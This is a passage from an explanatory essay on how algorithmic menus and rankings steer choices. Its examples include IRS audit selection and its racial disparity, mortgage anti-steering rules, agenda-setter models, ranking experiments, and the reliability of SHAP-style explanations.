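The disparity reversed, and the average selected return understated the tax owed by more. The disparity also reversed when the researchers ranked returns by the errors that random audits had actually found, so bad predictions cannot fully explain it. The largest amounts of unpaid tax came from people who hid so much business income that they appeared poor enough for the credit, and this group was disproportionately non-Black. Mistakes about which children a taxpayer may claim were more common among Black claimants. Such a mistake can cost the government no more than the maximum credit, but the tax lost to hidden income has no such limit. The returns with hidden income had always been available for selection, but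 a score built around credits gave them little weight.

The IRS had a practical reason to prefer credits. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income cost it $369.70 on average, compared with $23.09 for other EITC returns. Under the broader target, such returns would rise from 3% to 93% of those audited, and the cost of EITC audits would increase almost tenfold. Elzayn and colleagues found that the extra underreporting detected would be worth much more than the added cost. With a fixed number of experienced auditors, though, the agency would have to audit fewer people at first. Their simulation also leaves out other legitimate aims, such as deterring evasion.

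The target does not account for the entire gap. Selecting returns by actual credit overclaims would have produced a gap of 1.08 percentage points between Black and other claimants, but the real gap was 1.96. Part of the rest may come from faulty predictions. For example, the birth records the IRS uses to check family relationships lacked the father's identity more often for children claimed by Black taxpayers.

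The ranking of returns for audit also depends on how the model expresses risk. A model that predicts whether a return contains an error ranks a 90% chance of a $300 error above a 40% chance of a $20,000 error, while a model that predicts the amount reverses that order. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) studied how this choice affects the distribution of audits across incomes. They had noticed that the IRS audited the lowest earners as often as the highest, even though underreporting becomes more common as income rises. The later study found no evidence that the same choice caused the racial gap among EITC claimants.

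An agency's own performance figures can hide the problem. According to GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024), the IRS judged its selection system mainly by how few audits left the tax due unchanged. It counted an audit as a change when the taxpayer failed to answer its letters, and IRS officials said Black taxpayers were less likely to respond. Because the agency uses past results to plan new audits, it could select people who tend not to reply and count those audits as successes.

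### What the IRS has changed since

In May 2023 IRS commissioner Danny Werfel acknowledged the disparity and sent the Senate the agency's initial findings. That September the IRS (2023) announced that it had changed how its risk scores used information about where children live. It also promised to run two pilots of other selection methods and publish the results.

TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax, describes the changes that followed the study. The IRS introduced a new scoring model in 2024. One pilot would replace the existing rules with a machine learning model. Another, which began that August, selects returns for their business expenses, in line with the study's findings. In a year, the number of EITC audits that the responsible division started fell from 183,607 to 86,521,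 while its other audits rose from 64,526 to 160,107.

Reducing the number of audits does not necessarily make selection fairer. If the IRS had halved every claimant's chance of an audit, the rates of 3.00% and 1.04% would have become 1.50% and 0.52%, and the ratio between them would have stayed the same. Measuring a change in the ratio requires estimating race again among the people selected. The IRS planned to do this only after most of the audits had closed, and TIGTA found that the IRS had set no goal for reducing the disparity. The agency agreed to define measures and monitor them every year. In its *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024), the Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity had called the changes promising but could not tell whether they would work.

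Staff cuts have since made the more expensive target harder to adopt. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* (2026) reports that the IRS had 17,517 people in auditing and collections in January 2026, almost 10,000 fewer than in fiscal 2024. In fiscal 2025 it started 26% fewer audits of people earning over $400,000. Hood's *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (2026) still found audits concentrated among the highest and lowest earners.

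Records also remain incomplete. The inspector general reviewed five high-impact AI systems that help the IRS select its work. Two had no documented impact assessment and four had no documentation of data quality tests, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026).

### A law that reserves places on the menu

US mortgage law deals with missing options more directly, by listing some that a borrower should see. In September 2010 the Federal Reserve issued a rule for loan originators, including mortgage brokers and loan officers. It bars them from steering a borrower into a loan that is against her interest in order to earn more (Federal Register, 2010). It also bans basing their pay on any of the loan's terms except the amount borrowed.

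A borrower would struggle to prove why a broker recommended one loan over another. The regulation, at 12 CFR 1026.36(e), therefore includes a safe harbour, which protects originators from a charge of steering if they present certain loans. UWM's *Anti-Steering Disclosure*, a mortgage lender's sample form, lists them for a borrower who wants a fixed rate:

- the loan with the lowest interest rate
- the loan with the lowest rate that has none of several risky features, among them a balance that can grow, a prepayment penalty, interest-only payments and a large final payment due within the first seven years
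- the loan with the lowest total of origination fees and points (upfront charges, some of which buy a lower rate)

One loan can fill more than one of these places. The originator must draw the options from a significant number of the lenders it regularly works with, and must believe in good faith that the borrower is likely to qualify for them. It may show the borrower more than three loans if it highlights the ones that meet the criteria. On another lender's form, Amplify's *Anti-Steering Certification*, the originator and the applicant both sign to confirm which kinds of loan the applicant saw. The signed form is also a record of the menu.

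Checking compliance doesn't require inspecting the scoring model. If such a rule had covered the branch customer, and D had the lowest interest rate as well as the lowest cost, the menu would have had to include it regardless of D's profit.

The actual rule would not have helped her, because it applies only to closed-end loans secured by a home. It also targets the originator's pay, so a bank that lends its own money can still rank loans by its own profit. The options shown can still leave out a cheaper mortgage from a lender the originator does not usually work with. The safe harbour is optional, and an originator who ignores it loses a defence but does not necessarily break the law. Its criteria cover interest rates, fees and a fixed list of risky features, so a borrower who mainly wants the right to pause her payments, for example, may not be shown a loan that allows it.

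### Which omissions need a reason

Every menu has to leave something out, and so does anyone who decides which proposals reach a vote. Reading out all 12 loans, most of them unavailable to this customer, would waste her time. If the law required a reason for every omission, lenders would attach a long list that almost nobody read, and D would be as hard to find as before.

This is a good argument against explaining each omission separately, but many omissions can share an explanation. One statement of the eligibility rules covers all five loans those rules removed. The menu doesn't need to explain leaving out an option that is worse than a displayed one in every respect the chooser cares about.

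D was available to the customer and cheaper than anything on the screen. That should be enough to require an explanation for leaving it out, even if somebody only wanted a tidy display. The case for requiring one is stronger when the menu-setter gains from the omission, as the lender did here, and stronger still when the options are labeled as the best matches.

Missing options cannot always be identified by price. An official who asks for four ways to shorten a hospital waiting list, for example, has no single measure for finding those left out. In such cases, a workable rule might be to require a reason for the omission whenever someone affected, or a body entitled to ask, names a feasible option that was not on the list.

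The IRS audits fewer than 2% of EITC returns, so explaining why it passed over any particular one would be pointless. But when the omissions follow a pattern that leaves one group with far more of the audits, the agency should explain why it chose the target that produced that pattern.

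## Measuring how far the menu decides the choice

Leaving loan D off the screen made no difference to the customer if she would have taken loan A anyway. Measuring a menu's effect therefore requires comparing what people choose from it with what they would have chosen from a different menu. The difference measures steering, or changing what people choose by changing the menu. Some menus cause no steering because everyone finds what they wanted, while others almost completely determine what people choose, even though they are free to say no.

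### A take-it-or-leave-it offer

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies local referendums in which an official, whom it calls the agenda setter, proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. The official might be a school superintendent, for example. If voters reject the proposal, spending reverts to a fall-back level, usually fixed by law.

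In an invented example of Romer and Rosenthal's model, spending is now 40 and will stay there if the voter rejects the setter's proposal. The voter wants 60 and judges any other figure by its distance from 60. The setter wants as much spending as possible. Because 40 is 20 below the voter's ideal, she will accept anything up to 80, which is 20 above it (Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter says yes). The setter therefore proposes 80, and the voter accepts. If she could have chosen any figure, spending would have been 60.

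Controlling the offer is worth 20 to the setter. The voter gains nothing from her vote, because 80 is as far from what she wanted as 40 was. The official record would show only that she approved doubling the budget.

When the fall-back is below her ideal, the highest offer she accepts is twice her ideal minus the fall-back:

| Fall-back | Highest offer she accepts | Excess over an open choice of 60 |
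|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70 | 10 |
| 40 | 80 | 20 |
| 20 | 100 | 40 |
| 0 | 120 | 60 |

The setter can extract more when the fall-back is worse. In Romer and Rosenthal's example, a highway department can win approval for a more expensive new bridge if the old one is in worse condition. They also warned that zero-base budgeting, in which a programme's budget drops to zero unless legislators renew it, could raise spending on any programme that legislators could not bear to lose. Reformers had hoped it would cut waste.

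Romer and Rosenthal proposed testing the model on school districts in Oregon. A district there could levy a certain amount without a vote. That amount depended on a 1916 figure that grew by 6% a year and that current officials could not influence. If the model is right, districts with a low figure should have spent more than similar districts with a high one. Romer and Rosenthal were still developing this test when the article appeared.

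A borrower who will lose her job unless she fixes her car may accept a loan that a customer with savings would refuse, so the same menu can influence their choices to very different degrees. Anyone measuring a menu's influence should therefore find out what happens to people who reject every option.

### When the setter has less power, or more

In this model, the setter makes a single offer and knows exactly what the voters will accept. All the voters turn out and understand the proposal. Algorithmic menus often depart from these assumptions, sometimes in the chooser's favour.

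A setter has less power when unsure what the chooser wants. Suppose the setter thinks the voter's ideal is equally likely to be 60 or 55. A voter who wants 55 accepts nothing above 70. Offering 80 would then produce 80 half the time and 40 the other half, an average of 60, while an offer of 70 is certain to pass. The setter therefore offers 70, which is 10 less than a voter known to want 60 would accept. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) examines setters who face this uncertainty but may offer a menu instead of one proposal. Their best option can be to let the chooser pick freely, and she then often gets exactly what she wants.

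By this logic, data about customers can increase a lender's power. In the loan example, the vendor's model estimated how likely the customer was to accept each loan. The more accurate these estimates are, the less the lender has to concede to avoid a refusal.

In *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979), Romer and Rosenthal extended their analysis to uncertain turnout and to a series of elections. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) identifies conditions under which repeated proposals give the agenda setter dictatorial power, even though voters can hold out for a better offer. The setter must be free to adjust each proposal to the current default and always able to find a further change that enough voters will support. Bundling a policy with unrelated benefits makes such changes easier to find.

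A setter may also control what the chooser knows. In *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023), the setter decides how much evidence to provide about a proposal. When the two sides' interests are far enough apart, the setter does best by revealing part of the truth, which increases its power over the outcome. A comparison site is in a similar position if it chooses both the loans it lists and the facts printed beside them.

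Choosers who cannot evaluate an offer may become suspicious of it. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) models a proposer who privately knows which policies are feasible and proposes one. In the paper's example, a policy with value *x* gives the proposer *x* and the responder 2 − *x*, while doing nothing gives both zero. The values are random with an average of 1, so the average policy gives each side 1, and about 86% of all policies benefit both sides.

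If the responder can never evaluate a proposal, the proposer submits the policy with the highest *x*. With three feasible policies, the highest value averages 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.83. That leaves the responder 0.17 on average, so she should approve. A fourth policy raises the average highest value to 2.08, so she should reject any proposal, even though most of the policies would benefit her.

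A small chance of scrutiny improves proposals more than it improves trust. With eight feasible policies and a one-in-four chance that the responder can evaluate the proposal, the proposer proposes a policy that is good for both sides in about 84% of cases. A responder who cannot evaluate the proposal still approves it only about 17% of the time. If a policy were drawn at random instead, the proposer's average payoff would rise from 0.58 to 0.90 and the responder's from 0.10 to 1.03.

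Ali and colleagues also consider requiring the proposer to offer several options. This can help both sides if the menu is broad relative to the set of feasible policies, but a narrow menu can make agreement less likely than a single proposal would. A customer who sees three loans on a screen can't tell whether the lender chose them from four or from 60, and a wary customer has reason to treat those cases differently. A lender that wants customers to trust its menu could start by stating how many loans it considered.

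### What people chose from ranked lists

These models assume that people calculate carefully, but many borrowers do not. In *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, Schleef (2026) observed 298 people choosing from lists of lotteries that paid $0, $5 or $10 with different probabilities. He first measured each participant's attitude to risk. Then, in every round, software ranked 20 lotteries and showed the participant the top ten.

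Participants completed ten rounds with each of two rankings, in random order. One ranking sorted the lotteries by how good they should be for that participant. The other also gave weight to the platform's interest in paying out as little as possible. Participants did not know how either ranking worked, but a coloured label showed which one they were seeing.

The platform's ranking reduced the average expected value of the lotteries people chose by $0.72, or about 13%. Participants partly protected themselves by looking further down the platform's list. On average, they picked roughly the fifth item from it, compared with the third from the list designed for them.

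The $0.72 figure probably overstates how much participants lost by their own standards, because the platform's ranking gave cautious people safer lotteries and risk-seeking people riskier ones. The ranking also changed both which ten lotteries appeared and their order, so the experiment cannot show how much of the loss came from each change.

Schleef then gave each of the 298 participants $1 that they could spend to raise their odds of getting either ranking for ten final rounds. 150 paid to favour the better ranking, 88 paid to favour the worse one, and 60 paid nothing. Participants paid only about $0.15 more for each extra dollar they stood to gain from the better ranking. Schleef concludes that people underestimate the value of good recommendations.

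The prices he set weaken that conclusion. Participants already had a 50% chance of getting the better ranking, and they had to give up the whole dollar to make it certain. The rankings differed by $0.72 on average, so certainty was worth only $0.36, and someone who cared only about money would normally have kept the dollar. The 88 people who paid for the worse ranking are better evidence that many participants could not tell which ranking was better for them, even after ten rounds with each.

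It is unclear how far such results carry over to real markets. Reading ten lotteries takes seconds, while comparing ten mortgages can take days, so a real list might steer people more. But a borrower has much more to gain from looking further than someone playing for a bonus that averaged $5.79.

The field experiments that Schleef reviews had mixed results. The travel site Expedia showed some visitors hotels in random order and others its usual ranking. Ursu's 2018 analysis found that the ranking affected which hotels people looked at, but had no further effect on what they bought once she accounted for which hotels they had looked at. A low position can still reduce a hotel's bookings, because visitors are unlikely to book a hotel they never look at.

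Zhang and colleagues randomised the position and price of films on a video service, and found that demand for prominently placed films was less sensitive to price. If the same is true of loans, a lender could charge more for the loan it lists first. Ranking can also help customers find products. In an experiment at the furniture retailer Wayfair, Donnelly and colleagues found that personalised rankings led shoppers to search more and made them more likely to buy.

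Researchers also disagree about why people favour the top of a list, and the answer affects their estimates of how much a better ranking would help. People may stop early because searching is tiring, or because they believe that the best items come first. Fong, Natan and Pantle found that both explanations matter. A model that leaves out beliefs overestimates how tiring people find scrolling, and therefore how much they would gain from a better ranking. Beliefs can also change, so customers who learn that a site puts its most profitable loans first may begin to scroll, as Schleef's participants did, even though scrolling is still as tiring as before.

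A lender has to measure the menu's effects on its own screen, because effects found for hotels, furniture and films may not apply to loans or insurance policies.

### When a narrower menu helps

A menu that removes options can also improve decisions. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,600 people to play a game about fighting a forest fire on a grid of 100 tiles. At each step, the player put out one burning tile, while the other fires could spread to nearby healthy tiles. The score was the number of healthy tiles left at the end.

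An AI agent trained on the game rated every burning tile, and the system let the player choose only among tiles rated close to the best. The system rescaled the ratings so that the best tile scored 1 and the worst scored 0, then kept every tile within a set margin of the best. For example, if five tiles scored 1.00, 0.93, 0.88, 0.60 and 0, and the margin was 0.15, the player could choose among the three tiles that scored at least 0.85.

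The actual system also adds a small random amount, typically around 0.01, to every score except the highest. This occasionally admits an option just outside the margin. The randomness also makes average results change smoothly with the margin, so the designers can find a good margin with fewer trials.

A margin of 0 leaves the player only the AI's top-scoring option (apart from the random term), while a margin of 1 leaves every option. Between those values, the length of the menu depends on the situation. For example, if the second-best option scores 0.70, the player sees only the best one, whereas a fixed cut-off of three would also show two weaker options.

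Because of the rescaling, adding a very bad option can bring another option onto the menu. Suppose the five original ratings were 10, 9.3, 8.8, 6 and 0, and someone adds a much worse option rated −20. The scale now runs from −20 to 10, so the option rated 6 moves from 0.60 to 0.87 and joins the menu, even though its original rating hasn't changed. An investigator who finds an unexpected option on such a menu should therefore check the worst candidate as well as the best.

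With the best margin, around 0.1, players scored 29.65% better than people playing unaided and 2.31% better than the AI agent alone. These percentages refer roughly to tiles lost, so the system prevented about 30% of the losses that unaided players suffered, while the AI alone would have prevented about 28%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the AI, and the human choice added a little.

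Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one toy game. The 2.31% may also be slightly inflated, since they tried many margins and reported the best. Still, the result shows that people can do better with fewer options, even when they cannot override the menu.

The difference from the budget referendum is mainly the menu-setter's goal. The AI agent had learned to save trees, which was also the player's goal, and it was much better at this than the player. The budget setter wanted more spending than the voter did. A loan site that applied the same margin rule to expected commission would remove the loans that paid it least. Before accepting that a shorter menu is for the chooser's benefit, an auditor needs to check what the score measures and whether it predicts good outcomes better than choosers do.

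People also seem to do better when they cannot choose outside the menu. For *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) asked 2,751 people which of 16 categories the objects in blurry images belonged to. A classifier, a program that estimates the probability of each category, narrowed the options to a prediction set, a short list meant to include the right answer. The researchers used images with known answers to set the threshold for including a category, so that the list would contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time.

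In the strict version, participants had to choose from the list. The lenient version added an "Other" button that let them pick any category. Participants without help were correct on 76.0% of images, and the classifier alone on 84.8%. Across the useful range of thresholds, participants were more accurate with the strict version than with the lenient one, presumably because they used "Other" too often when the right answer was already on the list.

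This result suggests that an escape option isn't an obvious safeguard. But the images had verifiable answers and the list had an error rate known in advance, and most loan menus have neither. A customer who wants a loan that isn't listed may also know something about her finances that the lender does not.

### People who would have been right without the menu

Under the strict version, a participant cannot answer correctly if the correct category is missing from the menu. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) define harm as the system causing someone to answer wrongly when they would have answered correctly alone.

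Average accuracy can hide the harm a menu does. In an invented example, experts judge 1,000 cases and get 760 right without help. A menu system corrects 110 of their mistakes but turns 20 of their correct answers into wrong ones because it leaves out the right option. They now get 850 right, a rise of nine percentage points. But if the cases are patients, the 20 who were harmed are different people from the 110 who benefited.

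The harm rate here is 2%. To estimate it before switching the system on, the designers can ask experts to answer without a menu and count how often the menu would have left out an answer they got right. This estimate is valid only if removing wrong options never causes someone to miss a right answer that is still on the list. Straitouri and colleagues say that nobody can verify this, because it concerns what the same person would have chosen from two different lists at the same moment. A weaker assumption about averages is testable, but it gives only lower and upper limits on the harm, which are often far apart.

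Using the same kind of blurry images, they found that every restriction they examined caused some harm. They also found a trade-off between accuracy and harm. Limiting harm to at most 1% of cases ruled out the settings with the highest average accuracy. Someone should decide openly how much harm to accept for a higher average, because otherwise a threshold in a settings file will determine it.

The method needs cases where the right answer eventually becomes known. A hospital can often learn the true diagnosis. A lender may learn that a customer repaid her loan, but not whether another loan would have suited her better. The lender can still ask some customers what they want before showing them the menu, and record how often the menu leaves it out.

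### Testing a live menu by randomising it

The most direct way to measure steering is to show different menus to similar people. Suppose a lender randomly divides 2,000 customers into two equal groups and offers everyone the same three loans. In the group that sees a particular loan listed first, 46% take it, compared with 31% in the group that sees it listed third. Random assignment should make the groups otherwise alike, so the 15-point gap estimates the effect of position.

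Another 2,000 customers would give a slightly different gap. The standard error, which measures this uncertainty, is

√(0.46 × 0.54 / 1,000 + 0.31 × 0.69 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0215,

or about 2.15 percentage points. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of about 4 points either way, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11 to 19 points. Chance is a very unlikely explanation for a gap that large.

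If nobody avoids a loan because it is listed first, the result divides customers into three groups. Of every 100, 31 take the loan even in third place, 54 refuse it even in first place, and the other 15 take it in first place but not in third. The menu therefore has considerable influence, but most customers would make the same choice in either position.

The lender can't tell from the test whether those 15 customers were worse off without knowing what they would have taken instead. If the loan costs $200 a year more than their alternative, putting it first costs each of them $200 a year, or an average of $30 for every customer who sees the screen. If the loan costs $200 a year less, putting it first saves them the same amount.

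To separate order from content, the lender can vary both independently. It could replace loan C with loan D for half its customers, and for half of each group shuffle the order. Invented results for the average yearly cost of the loans people choose might look like this:

| Loans on the screen | Ranked by expected profit | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | $960 | $950 |
| A, B, D | $930 | $880 |

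Shuffling the original three loans saves customers $10, and replacing C with D in the lender's usual order saves $30. Doing both saves $80, twice the sum of the separate effects, because ranking by profit puts D at the bottom, where fewer people take it. If the lender had compared only the original menu with the version that made both changes, it would have found the $80 saving without learning that adding D saves more when D isn't always listed last.

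The same design can measure the effect of defaults. The lender pre-selects a loan for a random half of its customers and leaves every box empty for the rest. It should record separately how many people actively confirmed the pre-selected loan and how many just pressed "continue". If a language model writes the descriptions, the lender should test their wording separately.

Some precautions make the result easier to trust:

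- Assign each customer to one version permanently, so that someone who returns the next day doesn't see both.
- Decide on the main outcome and the number of customers before starting, because a lender that checks the results daily and stops when it likes them will find effects that aren't real.
- Count everyone who was assigned to a version, including those who left without choosing. One version may drive people away, and comparing only those who stayed would hide this.
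- Make the groups large enough for the smallest effect that matters. Detecting a difference between 30% and 33% with an 80% chance of success takes about 3,800 customers in each group.

A lender should test only versions of the menu that it would be willing to offer everyone. If it already knows that D is the cheapest loan and that the customer qualifies, it doesn't need an experiment to justify showing D. It also can't learn anything from a test about a loan that is missing from every version.

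The result also depends on what customers believe about the list. In the field experiments that Schleef describes, shoppers did not know that the site had changed the ranking, and many may have assumed that the first item was the best match. A lender's test would measure how position affects people who hold that belief. Labeling the list "in random order" might shrink the gap, and the lender could test this by adding the label for some customers.

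Tests in government are harder because a few officials make many decisions. If 20 caseworkers use one version of a screen for 50 files each and another 20 use a different version, the agency has 2,000 decisions but only 40 people. An unusually strict caseworker affects 50 results at once, so the formula above would make the estimate look much more precise than it is. Randomising the files within each caseworker's workload is better, because everyone then uses both versions and personal habits largely cancel out.

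A prime minister facing a financial crisis decides only once, so her advisers can't run a randomised test on her decision. They could instead give several dozen experienced officials the same briefing, with a different menu for each randomly chosen group. If recommendations hardly differ between the groups, the menu probably isn't determining the choice. If most officials pick the middle option whichever policy is there, the prime minister should ask for a different menu before choosing.

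## Explaining options picked by a score

A randomised test can show that customers take loan A more often when it is listed first, but not why the system listed it first. The system positioned the loan using a single score, 270, and a customer or an auditor may want to know how the system calculated it.

### Dividing up loan A's score

Feature attribution compares a score with a reference and divides the difference among the inputs. The best-known method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members.

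Loan A has a 0.30 chance of acceptance and a profit of $900, so it scores 270. Suppose the reference is a typical loan with a 0.40 chance of acceptance and a profit of $600, which scores 240. To explain the difference of 30, start with the reference loan and switch its inputs to A's values one at a time. The effect of each switch depends on which comes first:

| Order of switching | Effect of acceptance | Effect of profit | Total |
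|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance first | 240 to 180: −60 | 180 to 270: +90 | +30 |
| Profit first | 360 to 270: −90 | 240 to 360: +120 | +30 |
| Average | −75 | +105 | +30 |

The averages are the Shapley values. Compared with the typical loan, A lost 75 points because the customer was less likely to accept it, and gained 105 because it was more profitable.

For a model with *d* inputs, the Shapley value of input *i* is

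φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every group S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the group, and v(S) is the score when only the inputs in S have their real values. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the group S comes before *i*.

Two inputs have only two orders, but a model with 30 inputs has more than 500 million groups of other inputs to check for each input, so SHAP software usually checks only a sample. It also tends to fill in the missing inputs from a background set, often 100 records of other people, instead of a single reference.

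The calculation for loan A takes the 0.30 as given, but that number came from the vendor's model, the hardest part of the system to understand. Applying SHAP to that model would divide the 0.30 among facts about the customer, such as her income and existing debts. An investigator needs both calculations, and the lender can do only the first without the vendor's help.

Neither calculation explains why loan D is missing, because the −75 and +105 would be the same if the screen showed ten loans or if D did not exist.

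### The choice of comparison

The same loan gets different explanations when the reference changes:

| Loan A compared with | Effect of acceptance | Effect of profit | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical loan | −75 | +105 | +30 |
| Loan B | +42.5 | +27.5 | +70 |
| Loan C | −67.5 | +157.5 | +90 |
| Loan D | −120 | +240 | +120 |

Loan A ranks above loan B mainly because the customer is more likely to accept A, but her chance of accepting A counts against it when it is compared with any of the other loans. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) describes a similar effect in credit refusals, in which the main reason for a refusal changed with the comparison group even though the applicant's record and the model stayed the same.

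A lender could exploit this by picking the comparison that sounds best. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that the purpose of the explanation should determine the comparison. Someone who was refused wants to know why she was not approved, so they favour comparing her with an applicant who only just qualified. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method that allows such a comparison, but their illustration used a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every input. An applicant compared with that profile may learn how she differs from excellent borrowers instead of what kept her from qualifying.

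A contrastive explanation uses a rival option as the reference. To explain why C appeared rather than D, we can start from C's score of 180 and switch to D's values. D gains 37.5 points from its higher chance of acceptance and loses 67.5 from its lower profit, so it scores 30 points lower than C. This explains part of D's absence, once someone has found D by one of the "why not?" methods described earlier.

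Explanations for customers often leave out the reference. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper published by the Bank for International Settlements, repeats an example from an association of insurance supervisors. It tells a customer that driving history had a 40% impact on her premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. She can't tell whether her driving history raised or lowered the price, or whom she is being compared with. Explained the same way, loan A's score would be 58% profit and 42% acceptance, which hides that acceptance lowered the score.

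Counterfactual explanations describe what would have changed the result, instead of giving such percentages. Loan A would have lost first place to B if A's profit had been below about $667, because 0.30 × $667 is about 200, which is B's score. The Shapley values don't show how close A was to losing first place. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that ordinary customers may find counterfactuals more useful, such as being told that a lender would have approved their mortgage if their average debt had been 15% lower.

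### Explaining an order instead of a score

Ordinary SHAP explains a single number, so it can't be applied directly to a ranked list. *RankSHAP* (2024) adapts the Shapley rules to explain search engine rankings. *RankingSHAP* (2024) points out that explaining each document's score separately ignores the other documents in the list. It instead masks an input across the whole list and explains a number that describes the resulting order.

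One possible number is Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two lists put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It runs from 1 for identical lists to −1 for reversed ones. The lender's four ranked loans make six pairs, and their actual order is A, B, C, D:

| Inputs the ranking can use | Resulting order | Match with the actual order |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | All tied | 0 |
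| Profit only | A, B, C, D | 1 |
| Acceptance only | D, C, A, B | −0.67 |
| Both | A, B, C, D | 1 |

Averaging over the two orders as before gives profit a Shapley value of 1.33 and acceptance −0.33. The ranking exactly matches the order by profit, and the customer's likely preferences only count against that order.

This explanation includes D, because D was one of the four ranked loans. It still doesn't cover the eight loans that the eligibility rules and the risk filter had already removed, or explain why the screen has room for only three.

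### Changing the named cause

A faithful explanation names what caused the output. The obvious test is to change the named cause and see whether the output changes, but interactions between causes make this harder. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, four problems raise an applicant's risk score. A short credit history and heavy use of her credit limit add 4 points, but only when they occur together. A late payment record adds 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently.

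| Problem | Shapley value | Fall in score if she fixes only this |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit limit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If the bank gives the two reasons with the highest Shapley values, it names late payments and inquiries. But fixing either of the first two problems would help her more. If a credit bureau had misreported how much of her credit limit she was using, the explanation would give her no reason to check.

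Testing one cause at a time can also mislead. Suppose the model adds a penalty if either of two problems is present, and a person has both. Fixing only one leaves the penalty in place, so a tester who tries each fix alone would wrongly conclude that neither problem matters. The tester should change suspected causes together as well as separately.

Two standard tests can even rank two explanations of this applicant's score of 9.5 in opposite orders. The comprehensiveness test removes the named causes and measures how far the score falls. Naming credit history and late payments does better on this test, because removing them lowers the score by 7 points, compared with 5.5 for late payments and inquiries. The sufficiency test keeps only the named causes and measures how much of the score remains. Late payments and inquiries do better on this one, preserving 5.5 points compared with 3. Comprehensiveness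 is closer to what an applicant needs if she wants to improve her application, but a tester who reports only one result should explain why that test was the right one.

Another useful check is to run the explanation software on a model whose workings are known. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports that reading the wrong field in the output of LIME, a popular explanation tool, reversed every explanation. The test adopted afterwards runs LIME on a model known to rise with one input and checks that LIME reports a positive effect. A lender could do the same with its own formula. If Shapley software doesn't return −75 and +105 for loan A, it is either using a different reference or broken.

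### Repeating the explanation

If a small change to an applicant's record barely affects her score, it usually shouldn't change the main reason given for the score. An auditor can test this by raising her income by $10, rerunning the explanation and comparing the main reasons. The main reason may change legitimately if the model has a real threshold, such as two years in a job, or if two reasons are so nearly equal that their order means little. When two reasons are that close, the lender should report a tie.

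The reasons can also change when the applicant's details stay the same. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the model and the applicant fixed and reran SHAP with different background samples of 100 records. In one case from a German credit dataset, the model confidently predicted a bad outcome both times. The top three factors were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in one run, and savings, checking account status and credit history in another.

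Such complete reversals were unusual for that dataset, where the leading factor kept first place in about 96–97% of runs with the same kind of neural network. On the much larger Give Me Some Credit dataset, it did so in only 70.2% of runs. Pairs of runs on that larger dataset disagreed about the leading factor 42.9% of the time, and a better sampling method reduced this to 32.0%.

A stable explanation can still be wrong. Hwang and colleagues also replaced the random sample with a few representative profiles. The results varied much less between runs, but in 78–90% of comparisons on Give Me Some Credit, the top three factors differed substantially from those found with the full background data. A lender that chose this method for its consistency could therefore get inaccurate reasons.

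Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting how the explanation varies over several runs instead of presenting one run as the explanation. The extra runs need not take long. Explaining 9,000 applicants took them about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds each, so five runs for a single applicant who complains would take under a minute.

### Comparing methods

Data scientists often run several explanation methods on the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. One recalled a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

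The team then compared six methods on several models and datasets. One model was a neural network trained on records from COMPAS, a tool US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. For 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods, the two rankings of factors were negatively correlated for several defendants, so factors that one method ranked high tended to rank low in the other. Disagreement was generally stronger on German credit data, which has more inputs. The researchers also asked practitioners which of two conflicting explanations they would trust. In 86% of responses, the practitioners used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know.

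Methods sometimes disagree because they measure different things. For loan A, a simpler method might reset one input at a time to the typical loan's value. Resetting acceptance raises the score by 90 and resetting profit lowers it by 90, so the two look equally important, whereas profit is more important according to the Shapley values. Both calculations are correct, so *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends checking that two methods explain the same output, group the inputs in the same way and use the same reference before treating a disagreement as a sign of error.

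In *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025), several versions of SHAP picked the same ten most important factors on German credit data, but LIME picked only six of them. The SHAP versions are all based on the same calculation, so their agreement is weak evidence that the factors are right.

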